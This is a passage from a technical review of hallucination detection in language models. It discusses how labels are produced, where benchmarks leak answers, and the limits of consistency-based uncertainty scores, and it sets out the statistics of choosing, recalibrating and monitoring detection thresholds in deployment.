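so this 12-word answer gets 0.15 and the label "wrong". Any correct answer of six or more words would fail too. Meanwhile "23 episodes" gets 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

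Janiak and colleagues had three people check each of 200 answers that Mistral-7B gave to Natural Questions. People agreed with 40% of the hallucination labels assigned by ROUGE and 74% of those assigned by GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Each labeller caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. The researchers picked the sample to include many answers on which the two labellers disagreed, so these aren't error rates for ordinary answers. (The sample must also have included some agreements, despite what the appendix suggests, because with only disagreements the two recall figures would add up to 100%.) Still, about a quarter of the judge's hallucination labels in this sample were on answers that people considered correct, and mistakes of this kind push a threshold down.

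On the full set of Mistral's answers, with no example answers in the prompt, the judge accepted 39.0% and ROUGE accepted 7.8%. ROUGE must therefore have rejected at least four in five of the answers that the judge accepted. The AUROCs on these answers depend heavily on who did the labelling:

| Score | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
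| eRank (spread of the activations) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (the score behind INSIDE) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

With ROUGE labels, answer length beats every detector, presumably because ROUGE gives longer answers lower scores. Semantic entropy ranks last with these labels but first with the judge's. When Janiak and colleagues repeated each answer's content four times, the AUROC under ROUGE rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

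The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, is the result for perplexity in this table. That percentage is the loss divided by the lower AUROC. As a share of the starting AUROC, the drop is 31%. It is the largest drop among the published detectors, and not every result fell. On Llama-3.1-8B's trivia answers, perplexity and semantic entropy both did better with the judge's labels than with ROUGE's.

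#### Is length a serious rival?

Janiak and colleagues also argue that length can match complex detectors even with the judge's labels. They tried the length of the answer, the average length of ten samples, and the standard deviation of those lengths. When the prompt contained five example answers, the best length score averaged 0.751 on Llama and 0.713 on Mistral over three datasets. That matched Eigenscore (0.747 and 0.694) but was slightly below semantic entropy (0.773 and 0.732). Without examples in the prompt, semantic entropy's lead grew to 0.07 or more. These are single runs, so the smaller gaps could be noise.

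A threshold on answer length would be fragile in any case, because length depends on the prompt. When Janiak and colleagues asked for brief answers, wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as correct ones. When they asked for detailed answers, correct and wrong answers were equally long, about three times the length of the earlier wrong answers, and accuracy fell from 70% to 60%. A threshold set on the brief answers would have flagged nearly all the detailed ones. The drop in accuracy suggests that asking for longer answers causes some errors, so the link between length and errors isn't just a result of how answers were labeled.

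Studies also differ in how they label refusals. Janiak and colleagues count "I don't have enough information" as a hallucination, whereas Bakman and colleagues left refusals out. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers labelled wrong. A threshold with 90% recall can miss only 10% of the answers labelled wrong, so it has to flag most of the refusals. If a model refuses in much the same words every time, flagging its refusals could require a very low threshold.

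### Benchmarks that contain the answer

A detector can do well on a benchmark with perfect labels without recognizing errors. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) ran 22 detection methods on six datasets and tested some of them on 12 open models. Four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions) supply correct and hallucinated answers as part of the input, so the detector examines how the model processes those answers rather than anything the model wrote. If the hallucinated answers have a typical wording, a detector can learn that wording instead of how to recognize errors.

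To measure this, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that uses no language model. It turns each text into word counts, gives rare words more weight, and computes the cosine similarity between hallucinated and reference answers. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

Nobody could deploy this baseline, because it needs the reference answer. The published formula also gives one number per pair of answers, so it's unclear how the baseline ranks individual answers. A high AUROC for the baseline shows that the two kinds of answers differ in wording, but not that other detectors use the difference. A more direct test used DRIFT, a probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on changes in activations between layers. Its AUROC was 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers, but fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same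 benchmark's questions.

Supplied answers are also a poor basis for a threshold. A model tends to give its own text a higher probability than text from elsewhere, so uncertainty scores based on token probabilities are probably higher on supplied answers. A threshold chosen on supplied answers would then miss errors in the model's own answers.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran three checks on results with an AUROC above 0.85:

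- They resampled the test answers 1,000 times and required the lower end of the 95% interval to exceed 0.80.
- They shuffled the labels 30 times and checked that the average AUROC was close to 0.50.
- They required the detector to beat the word-count baseline by more than 0.05.

Three of the eight results in the verification table passed, and all three were on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. The first and third checks are useful, but the second can hardly fail, because randomly shuffling the labels gives an average AUROC of 0.50 for any score, including one that exploits leaked answers.

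HaluBench may have a wording problem too, but the paper gives conflicting figures for the word-count baseline there, about 0.50 in the text and 0.77 in the results table. On RAGTruth, every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 according to the text, but the table includes a 0.39 and a 0.78. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is also 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another. The finding about HaluEval is well supported, but the individual numbers may be unreliable.

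*PARALLAX* also reports that most methods without trained labels perform near chance. The benchmarks may explain this for methods that compare samples. HaluEval, MedHallu and TruthfulQA pair each question with one correct and one wrong answer. A score that depends only on the question, such as semantic entropy, is the same for both answers, so its AUROC over complete pairs is 0.50 however good the score is. INSIDE got exactly 0.50 on HaluEval and MedHallu. RAGTruth's human labels are for answers from older models, and the variation among Llama-3.3-70B's own samples may be only weakly related to whether another model's answer was right.

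### Two small models and four detectors

In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested four detectors on models small enough to fit on a phone or laptop. They ran Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B at 4-bit precision on 200 trivia questions each. The token-margin detector uses token probabilities. The other three detectors use five samples per question. They are semantic entropy, a lexical baseline that measures word overlap, and SelfCheckGPT, which counts contradictions.

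| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B: AUROC (95% interval) | Qwen2.5-3B: AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Token margin | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Lexical baseline | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |

Mittal and Mittal conclude that the detector ranking "actively inverts" between the models, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.80. Four detectors are too few to support that conclusion. They can be ordered in 24 ways, and eight of those orderings give a correlation of at least 0.80 in either direction, so chance alone would produce a result this strong a third of the time. Even a perfect inversion would occur by chance one time in 24.

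The rankings are also unstable. Llama got 12 of the 200 questions right and Qwen got five. Qwen's AUROC therefore comes from 5 × 195 = 975 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and the gap of 0.036 between its best and worst detectors amounts to about 35 pairs. Moving a single correct answer past 35 wrong ones in one detector's ranking would close the gap. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the detectors are equally good, since all four scored the same answers and a paired comparison, which the audit doesn't report, would be more sensitive. Mittal and Mittal acknowledge the small number of correct answers and describe the inversion as a single counterexample, not a general result.

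The audit also tested an advance prediction that the lexical baseline would fall within the interval of at least one other sampling method. The prediction held on both models, but the test was easy to pass because the intervals were up to 0.36 wide. The baseline may still be a good choice because it doesn't need an entailment model, though it does need the five samples, contrary to the paper's summary of contributions.

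An operator would learn little about false alarms from these data. Qwen has only five correct answers, so each one changes its FPR by 20 percentage points. The audit also has no full-precision runs, so it can't show the effect of 4-bit precision.

#### Did the labeller fail?

On TruthfulQA, the same detectors had AUROCs of only 0.46 to 0.59, compared with 0.69 to 0.89 on trivia. Mittal and Mittal blame the labeller, which compares the words of an answer with the benchmark's multiple-choice options. It marked about 60% of answers correct, while published accuracy for models of this size is below 30%. (The published figures come from multiple-choice tests, so the comparison is rough.)

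The labeller is probably bad, but that may not fully explain the audit's low AUROCs. Suppose 30% of the answers were actually correct, and the labeller accepted all of those plus enough wrong ones to reach 60%. Half of the "correct" group would then be wrong answers. If the labeller's mistakes were random, an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.89 would shrink to between 0.60 and 0.70, which is still above everything the audit measured. The gap would be smaller if fewer than 30% of the answers were correct. Models may also repeat the same misconception in every sample. In *PARALLAX*, which took its labels from a different source, SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.54 on TruthfulQA over 12 models.

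The trivia labels are also suspect. An accuracy of 2.5% is very low, given that the much older OPT-13B got 26% of TriviaQA right in tests by Lin, Trivedi and Sun. Mittal and Mittal labelled the trivia answers by exact match, with word overlap as a fallback, and no judge checked the labels. If the models answered in full sentences, the labeller may have rejected many correct answers for their format, and the AUROCs would partly measure format.

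### Consistency is not correctness

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most uncertainty estimation methods for language models are a form of unsupervised clustering. The methods sort a model's outputs into groups without information about which group is right, so they measure the model's consistency rather than its correctness.

This is literally true of semantic entropy and close to true of methods that treat the samples as a network. One of them takes the eigenvalues λ of the graph Laplacian from the first section and computes

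$$U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k)$$

In the Olympics example, with three St. Louis answers and two Chicago answers, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the score is 2, the number of clusters. The score would be 1 whether all five answers were Chicago or all five were St. Louis.

The argument is weaker for P(True). Chen, Da and colleagues plot a model's activations and show that answers with high and low P(True) lie in different regions. But the model computes P(True) from those activations, so we should expect some separation, and that separation doesn't show that the score ignores correctness. Chen, Da and colleagues exempt plain token entropy, ensembles of separately trained models, and probes trained on correctness labels, such as SAPLMA, from their argument.

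#### Errors that the model repeats

The main danger is confident errors. In an example from Chen, Da and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of Australia says "Sydney" every time. A threshold low enough to catch that error also flags most of the consistent correct answers, as with the 15 misses in the first section's invented example.

The cost depends on how common such errors are. Suppose a share *e* of wrong answers score just like correct ones, and all other wrong answers score higher. For a recall target *r* above 1 − *e*,

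$$\text{FPR} = 1 - \frac{1-r}{e}$$

If *e* is 20%, reaching 90% recall requires flagging half of the correct answers, and reaching 95% requires flagging three quarters. The position paper gives no estimate of *e*. In the endoscopy benchmark of Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 8.9% of wrong answers had at least 80% agreement between samples. If those were the only confident errors, reaching 90% recall would add no false alarms in this simple model, and reaching 95% would require flagging 44% of correct answers.

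Chen, Da and colleagues want researchers to report recall at a false positive rate (FPR) below 0.1%, to show whether a detector catches confident errors. But for consistency scores, a threshold that flags fewer than one correct answer in 1,000 is very high, so it catches only the most uncertain errors. FPR at 95% or 99% recall would show more directly what share of correct answers is flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch confident errors too.

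#### Sensitivity to settings

The position paper also criticizes the scores for depending on settings such as the number of samples, the temperature and how strictly the entailment model groups answers. For example, if five samples agree but a stricter entailment rule puts one of them, "St. Louis, Missouri", in its own cluster, discrete semantic entropy rises from 0 to 0.50. The threshold of 0.25 from the first section then flags a correct answer that it would have passed under the looser rule.

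Methods also differ in which questions they rate as uncertain. Chen, Da and colleagues compared the 10% of questions that each of three methods rated most uncertain, using Qwen2.5-32B and a set of science questions. The semantic entropy list shared about 24% of its questions with the eigenvalue list and 15% with the P(True) list (converted from the paper's overlap measure). Two random lists would share 10%, so the overlap is above chance but not by much, although ties in semantic entropy may lower it. The comparison doesn't show which method was right, and detectors that catch different errors could be useful together.

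Some practitioners reply that adjustable settings let them tune a detector to their needs. Chen, Da and colleagues answer that operators should tune the threshold, while the score should stay stable. They propose averaging a metric, typically AUROC, over a range of settings, which would reward methods that rank answers well under all of them. But AUROC can stay the same while every score shifts, so the average wouldn't show whether one threshold works across the settings. An operator can avoid this problem by fixing the settings and calibrating under them, but only until something changes.

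#### How much consistency still predicts

A model's samples often disagree when it is wrong, and there is still evidence for this when the labels are better. Using the judge's labels and prompts that included examples, Janiak and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.773 on Llama and 0.732 on Mistral. When they replaced ROUGE with the judge on Mistral's answers, its performance also fell the least of the published detectors they tested.

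Chen, Da and colleagues respond that easy cases dominate such averages. Both sides can be right, depending on the recall target. If the scores for correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.77 catches half of all errors while flagging about 15% of correct answers. To catch 90% of errors, it has to flag about 59% of correct answers. Such a detector may be good enough for sending the most doubtful answers to a reviewer, but it's a poor basis for promising that few errors get through.

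Another objection is that uncertainty should describe what the model believes, so a score that indicates high confidence in a learned misconception is working properly. Chen, Da and colleagues accept this for research on models but not for safety, and they point out that researchers already evaluate these scores against correctness. They propose using outside evidence by training on correctness labels, checking individual claims against external sources, and testing methods first on code and maths, where software can verify an answer.

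Using labels has some theoretical support. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models (2025)* studies a detector that is given only correct statements and can query a model without limit. Deciding whether the model hallucinates is then as hard as identifying an unknown language from examples, which is impossible in most cases. Reliable detection becomes possible if the detector is also given labelled wrong statements. The result assumes unlimited examples, so it doesn't show how many labels an operator needs. It also doesn't guarantee that a detector trained on one task will work on another, and the probes that Dubanowska and colleagues tested performed close to chance on new tasks.

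## Setting and maintaining a threshold in use

Before setting a threshold, an operator has to decide whether it should control the harm from mistakes, recall, or the number of answers that people review. These goals need different amounts of labelling, and distribution shift affects them differently.

### Weighing missed errors against false alarms

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Flagging the answer costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, because a flag does harm only if the answer is correct. Passing it costs *pM*. Flagging is cheaper when

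$$(1-p)F < pM \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

With the first section's nine-to-one costs, the cutoff is 10%.

A review costs money whether or not the flagged answer is wrong. If a review costs £2 and an error that reaches a customer costs £40, an answer is worth flagging when its probability of error exceeds a cutoff of 2/40, or 5%. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the errors they see, a flag saves less on average and the cutoff rises to 2/(0.8 × 40), or 6.25%.

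The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities, which depend on the base rate. The table applies the rule to the bell-curve detector, with a cost of 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss. The last column shows the cost of keeping the threshold at 0.72, where recall is 90%.

| Base rate | Threshold from the cost rule | Recall | FPR | Cost per 1,000 answers | Cost at 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.10 | 97% | 46% | 380 | 502 |
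| 20% | 0.59 | 92% | 28% | 365 | 369 |
| 5% | 1.37 | 73% | 8% | 200 | 269 |

At a 5% base rate, the threshold that minimises average loss misses about a quarter of the errors, so an operator who has promised customers 90% recall can't use it.

If only the base rate has changed, from π to π′, the operator can correct the probabilities without fitting anything again:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

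An answer with a 50% risk when the base rate is 40% has a 7% risk when the base rate is 5%. Without correcting for the base rate, the operator would keep the threshold at 0.10 and incur a loss of 449 per 1,000 answers instead of 200. A threshold set by recall does not need this correction.

### How many labels a recall target needs

To estimate a recall *r* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, an operator needs about

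$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, r(1-r)}{d^2}$$

wrong answers. For 90% recall and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 138. Nobody knows which answers are wrong before labelling them, so the operator has to label about 700 answers at a base rate of 20%, 2,800 at 5% and 6,900 at 2%. A margin of 3 points takes 384 wrong answers, or about 7,700 labels at a base rate of 5%.

Labelling only the flagged answers would take less work, but it would measure precision and not how many errors the detector misses. Those errors are among the answers that passed, where they are rare. With the bell-curve detector at a base rate of 5% and a threshold of 0.72, about 7 in 1,000 passed answers are wrong.

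The operator can reduce the number of labels needed from 2,800 to 2,500 by sampling flagged and passed answers separately, in the best proportion. An ideal scheme that concentrates on the most informative scores would still need about 1,800, and the operator would have to know the error rate at every score in advance.

### Fixing the share of flagged answers

An operator with no labels can still flag a fixed share of answers, for example the most uncertain half of each day's traffic. The threshold then follows the recent scores and the review load stays constant, but recall may change. The next table starts from the bell-curve detector at a base rate of 40%, where a threshold of 0.72 flags half of all answers.

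| Change | Recall at 0.72 | Share flagged at 0.72 | Recall when half are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 61% | 27% | 90% |
| Only the scores of wrong answers fall by 1 | 61% | 39% | 73% |
| Base rate falls to 5% | 90% | 27% | 97% |
| Base rate rises to 80% | 90% | 77% | 61% |

Flagging a fixed share of answers fully corrects for a shift that moves all scores equally. It works worst when the model starts making more errors, which is when the operator most needs the detector. Recall cannot exceed the flagged share divided by the error rate, so a team that can review 10% of answers will catch at most half of the errors if 20% of answers are wrong.

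### Recalibrating the probabilities with labels

The operator can use labels from the new data to refit the probabilities. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of an error by a constant *T* to make the probabilities more or less extreme. An answer with a stated risk of 50% keeps that risk whatever *T* is, so temperature scaling can't correct a uniform shift or a new base rate.

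Platt scaling, *p* = σ(*As* + *B*), can correct both because it also has an offset *B*. For the bell-curve detector, the correct curve has

$$A = 2, \qquad B = -2 + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If all scores fall by 1, *B* rises by 2 and *A* stays the same. A change in the base rate also affects only *B*. An operator who expects either change can therefore keep the old *A* and re-estimate only *B*.

Estimating *B* alone takes far fewer labels than setting a threshold to meet a recall target. With 500 labels at a base rate of 5%, a measured recall of 90% is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, but the operator can estimate *B* well enough to set the cost-rule threshold with a standard error of about 0.13. An error twice that size raises the cost only about 5% above the minimum. But if the two groups' scores have moved closer together, *A* has changed too, and the operator has to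 fit both numbers.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the risk curve never falls as the score rises. It merges neighbouring answers whenever the lower-scoring ones have a higher error rate. In the seven-answer example from the section on AUROC, the wrong answers scored 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and the correct ones 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. The fitted risk is 0% up to 0.2, 50% from 0.3 to 0.7, and 100% at 0.9. With so few labels, the 0% estimate is based on two answers and the 100% estimate on one, and the operator has only three distinct risk levels to use when choosing a cutoff.

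#### Calibrating by group

All three methods fit one curve to all questions, so the probabilities can be right on average but wrong for each topic. Fitting a separate curve for each topic requires labels for every topic, and some questions, such as those about medical law, belong to two topics.

Multicalibration allows groups to overlap. In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) formed groups by clustering numerical representations of the inputs and answers. Their algorithm finds the group with the largest calibration error, corrects that error, and repeats until every group's error is below a set limit.

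The table shows some of the paper's results with Mistral-7B. P(SelfContradict) and P(InputContradict) are variants of P(True) that test whether an answer contradicts itself or its input, respectively. The last column gives the Brier score from stating the same average risk for every answer, calculated from the error rates implied by the paper's accuracy figures. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Score and dataset | Brier score before | Brier score after | Same risk for every answer |
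|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), HaluEval summaries | 0.385 | 0.198 | 0.25 |
| P(True), TriviaQA | 0.247 | 0.182 | 0.21 |
| P(SelfContradict), TriviaQA | 0.644 | 0.213 | 0.21 |
| P(InputContradict), FEVER (fact checking) | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.25 |

The largest improvement, in the third row, is the least useful because, after calibration, P(SelfContradict) did no better than stating the average risk for every answer. Its accuracy and F1 also match those of a detector that accepts every answer. P(True) on HaluEval improved and remained informative, while the already good score on FEVER got slightly worse.

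Valentin and colleagues calibrated on a random 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest, so their results show how multicalibration performs without distribution shift. They write that the method needs little labelled data, but their TriviaQA calibration set had more than 14,000 answers. A service with a few hundred labels would have to use few groups or risk fitting noise.

### Adapting without labels

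Two methods from 2026 are meant to work without new labels. One retrains the model's stated confidence, and the other puts token entropies on a common scale.

*TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that trains a model on unlabelled questions from the new task. The model answers each question several times, and reinforcement learning rewards it for giving the majority answer and for stating a confidence close to the share of attempts that gave the same answer. If six of eight attempts give "St. Louis", the target confidence for that answer is 75%. The targets come from a slowly updated record of earlier answers, to stop the model from agreeing with itself more and more.

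The method helped considerably where calibration had failed to transfer. After calibration on maths problems, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.730 on Natural Questions, which the label-free training lowered to 0.290. For three models without prior calibration, the ECE after training ranged from 0.03 to 0.37 across eight benchmarks. The training also improved ranking, raising Qwen3-8B's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.56 to 0.80.

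An ECE of 0.29 is still far too high for a cost rule with a 10% cutoff. The method also shares the main weakness of consistency scores. If every sample repeats the same error, training pushes the stated confidence in that error towards 100%. Zhang and colleagues prove that their training target stays close to the ideal one if agreement is close to the true probability of being correct, but an operator needs labels to check that it is. Training also changes the model's weights and answers, so any threshold set beforehand has to be checked again.

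The calibrated entropy score (CES), published in May, leaves the model alone. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, compute the entropy of the next-token probabilities at every step of an answer. They compare the average entropy *h̄* and the highest entropy *h*<sub>max</sub> with a reference distribution *F*<sub>0</sub>, built from the tokens of correct answers:

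$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(\bar h)\cdot F_0(h_{\max})}$$

If the average entropy exceeds 70% of the reference tokens and the highest exceeds 99%, the score is √(0.70 × 0.99), or 0.83.

The threshold may need recalibrating for each model, although Villani and colleagues write that the score is comparable across models and tasks "without threshold recalibration". For a long correct answer, the second factor in the formula approaches 1 and the first approaches *F*<sub>0</sub> at the mean entropy, which depends on the shape of the entropy distribution. The score settles near 0.71 for a model whose token entropies are spread evenly over a range, and near 0.95 for a model that gives 90% of tokens zero entropy and the rest one shared higher value. A threshold of 0.8 would pass nearly all long correct answers from the first model and flag nearly all of those from the second.

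The main evidence for the score is its AUROC over ten models and eight datasets, which can't settle the question. Each test used the same 500 answers both to build the reference and to measure the AUROC. In the detailed results for Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the label-free version of CES beat plain average entropy in 10 of 16 comparisons, by about 0.02 at most. The paper's appendix suggests choosing a threshold by plotting recall against FPR on samples set aside for that purpose, which again requires labels.

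The label-free version builds the reference from all answers, right and wrong. In the median experiment, 27% of answers were wrong, and the entropy distributions of right and wrong answers differed by at most 0.10. If right and wrong answers are about equally long, including the wrong ones shifts the reference by only about 0.03. An operator could therefore rebuild the reference from a few hundred unlabelled answers after a model update. This could correct for a change in the general level of entropy, but, like flagging a fixed share of answers, it would also hide part of a real increase in errors.

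### Combining several scores

Valentin and colleagues found that no single score did best on all their datasets, so they fitted a logistic regression to the log-odds of all the calibrated scores. On TriviaQA, this raised accuracy from 80% for the best single score to 86% and lowered the Brier score from 0.143 to 0.111. The gains on the other three datasets were smaller, and most of the benefit there could be had with few model calls. On HaluEval, a combination that needs two calls did as well as the full one.

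Bakman and colleagues ran a similar test with their 19 UE methods and only 100 calibration answers. The table gives the PRR for some of their combinations.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, trivia | GPT-4o-mini, trivia | Llama-3-8B, maths | GPT-4o-mini, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Mean of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Mean of normalised scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
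| Linear model on calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Decision tree | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Averaging raw scores works badly because their scales differ, so a score with large values dominates the mean. Subtracting each score's average and dividing by its standard deviation puts the scores on a common scale and requires no labels. The largest gain over the best single method, 0.06, came from the mean of these normalised scores on GPT-4o-mini's trivia answers, but on Llama's maths answers the same mean was 0.10 worse than the best single method. The linear model, trained on scores that isotonic regression had turned into probabilities, was safer because it never did worse than the best single method.

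The comparison somewhat disadvantages the ensembles, because an operator wouldn't know in advance which single method is best. But the ensemble needs more than 100 labels, because it includes LARS, which had its own training labels. Bakman and colleagues report that combining only unsupervised methods also beats the best single unsupervised method. Running every method also takes much more computation than running one.

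A hundred answers may be enough to combine scores, but they are too few to set a recall threshold. At a base rate of 20% they contain 20 errors, so a measured recall of 90% has a standard error of almost 7 points. The test measured only PRR, so it doesn't show whether a threshold on the combined score would hold on new data. Averaging could cancel shifts in opposite directions, but not a shift common to most scores, such as one caused by longer answers.

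### From launch to the next model update

These studies all rely on benchmarks. The teams at Amazon and JPMorgan Chase, where Villani and colleagues work, both aim at production use but evaluated their methods on public datasets. The results don't show how many alerts a live detector raises or how quickly its recall drifts. The procedure below is therefore based on statistics and controlled experiments. Its numbers come from the bell-curve detector and assume a service that answers 2,000 questions a day, gets 20% of them wrong and aims for 90% recall.

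#### Launch

First, the operator fixes everything that affects the scores: the model version, prompt, temperature, number of samples, exact formula, and treatment of refusals and unreadable output. The service then runs for a trial period, and reviewers label a random sample of 700 answers, of which about 140 should be wrong. Two people should label part of the sample independently, to catch correct answers labelled as wrong.

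Before choosing a threshold, the operator should check whether the detector is worth using. With an AUROC of 0.70, for example, a threshold that catches 90% of hallucinations also flags about 70% of correct answers, and switching to a different detector would help more than tuning the threshold.

The split conformal rule sets the threshold at the 14th-lowest score among the 140 wrong answers. The true recall then has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. An operator who wants more certainty can use the 8th-lowest score instead, which gives a 97% chance that the true recall is at least 90% if the answers are exchangeable and no scores tie. The lower threshold also raises the FPR from 24% to about 34%.

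#### Monitoring

Without labels, the operator can track the share of flagged answers, the distribution of scores, the length of answers and the share of refusals every day. The detector should flag about 37% of answers, with a standard error of 1 percentage point over a day's traffic. If all scores fell by 1, the flagged share would drop to 16%, and the operator would notice on the first day.

Recall can fall even when the share of flagged answers stays steady. If the scores fell by 1 while the base rate of errors rose from 20% to 57%, the detector would still flag 37% of answers but would miss four in ten errors. Reviewers should therefore also label a random sample of about 100 answers a week, including answers that passed. If the base rate is still 20% and recall is still 90%, about 20 of the sampled answers should be wrong, and the detector should have missed about two of those.

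A simple rule is to investigate when the detector misses at least 5 of the 20 errors in a week's sample. If recall is still 90%, this happens by chance in about 4% of weeks, or twice a year. If recall has fallen to 61%, the rule catches the fall in the first week 94% of the time. If it has fallen only to 82%, the chance of an alarm is 28% each week. After seven weeks, the pooled samples contain about 140 errors, enough to estimate recall to within 5 points if it stayed constant over that time.

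When an alarm turns out to be real, the operator can send more answers to review while reviewers label a larger sample. The AUROC on that sample shows whether a new threshold is enough or the operator needs a better score.

#### After a model update

A new model version needs its own threshold, even if users ask the same questions. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how far thresholds can differ between models, although its task was not error detection. It used the total entropy of the first 64 tokens to help decide whether a model should reason step by step. Its cutoffs for seven models ranged from 10 to 39, although three models shared a cutoff of 32.

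Before the switch, the operator runs the new version on the 700 stored questions, plus some recent ones if the traffic has changed. Reviewers have to label the new answers, because the old labels apply only to the old answers. Reference answers from the first round make the labeling faster.

Suppose the new model makes half as many errors, so only 70 of the 700 answers are wrong, and all its scores are lower by 1. The old threshold of 0.72 flags about 43 of the 70 wrong answers, a recall of 61%, plus or minus 11 points. This is clearly below the target, so the operator sets a new threshold at the 7th-lowest score among the 70. The new threshold's true recall has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points instead of 2.5, because there were fewer errors to calibrate on. Labelling another 700 answers from the new model would bring the standard deviation back to 2.5.

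If both versions serve users during a gradual rollout, each should keep its own threshold. When it isn't known which version produced an answer, using the lower threshold protects recall for both but causes more false alarms. Weekly sampling should start over with the new version, because pooling its samples with older ones could hide a drop in recall for weeks.
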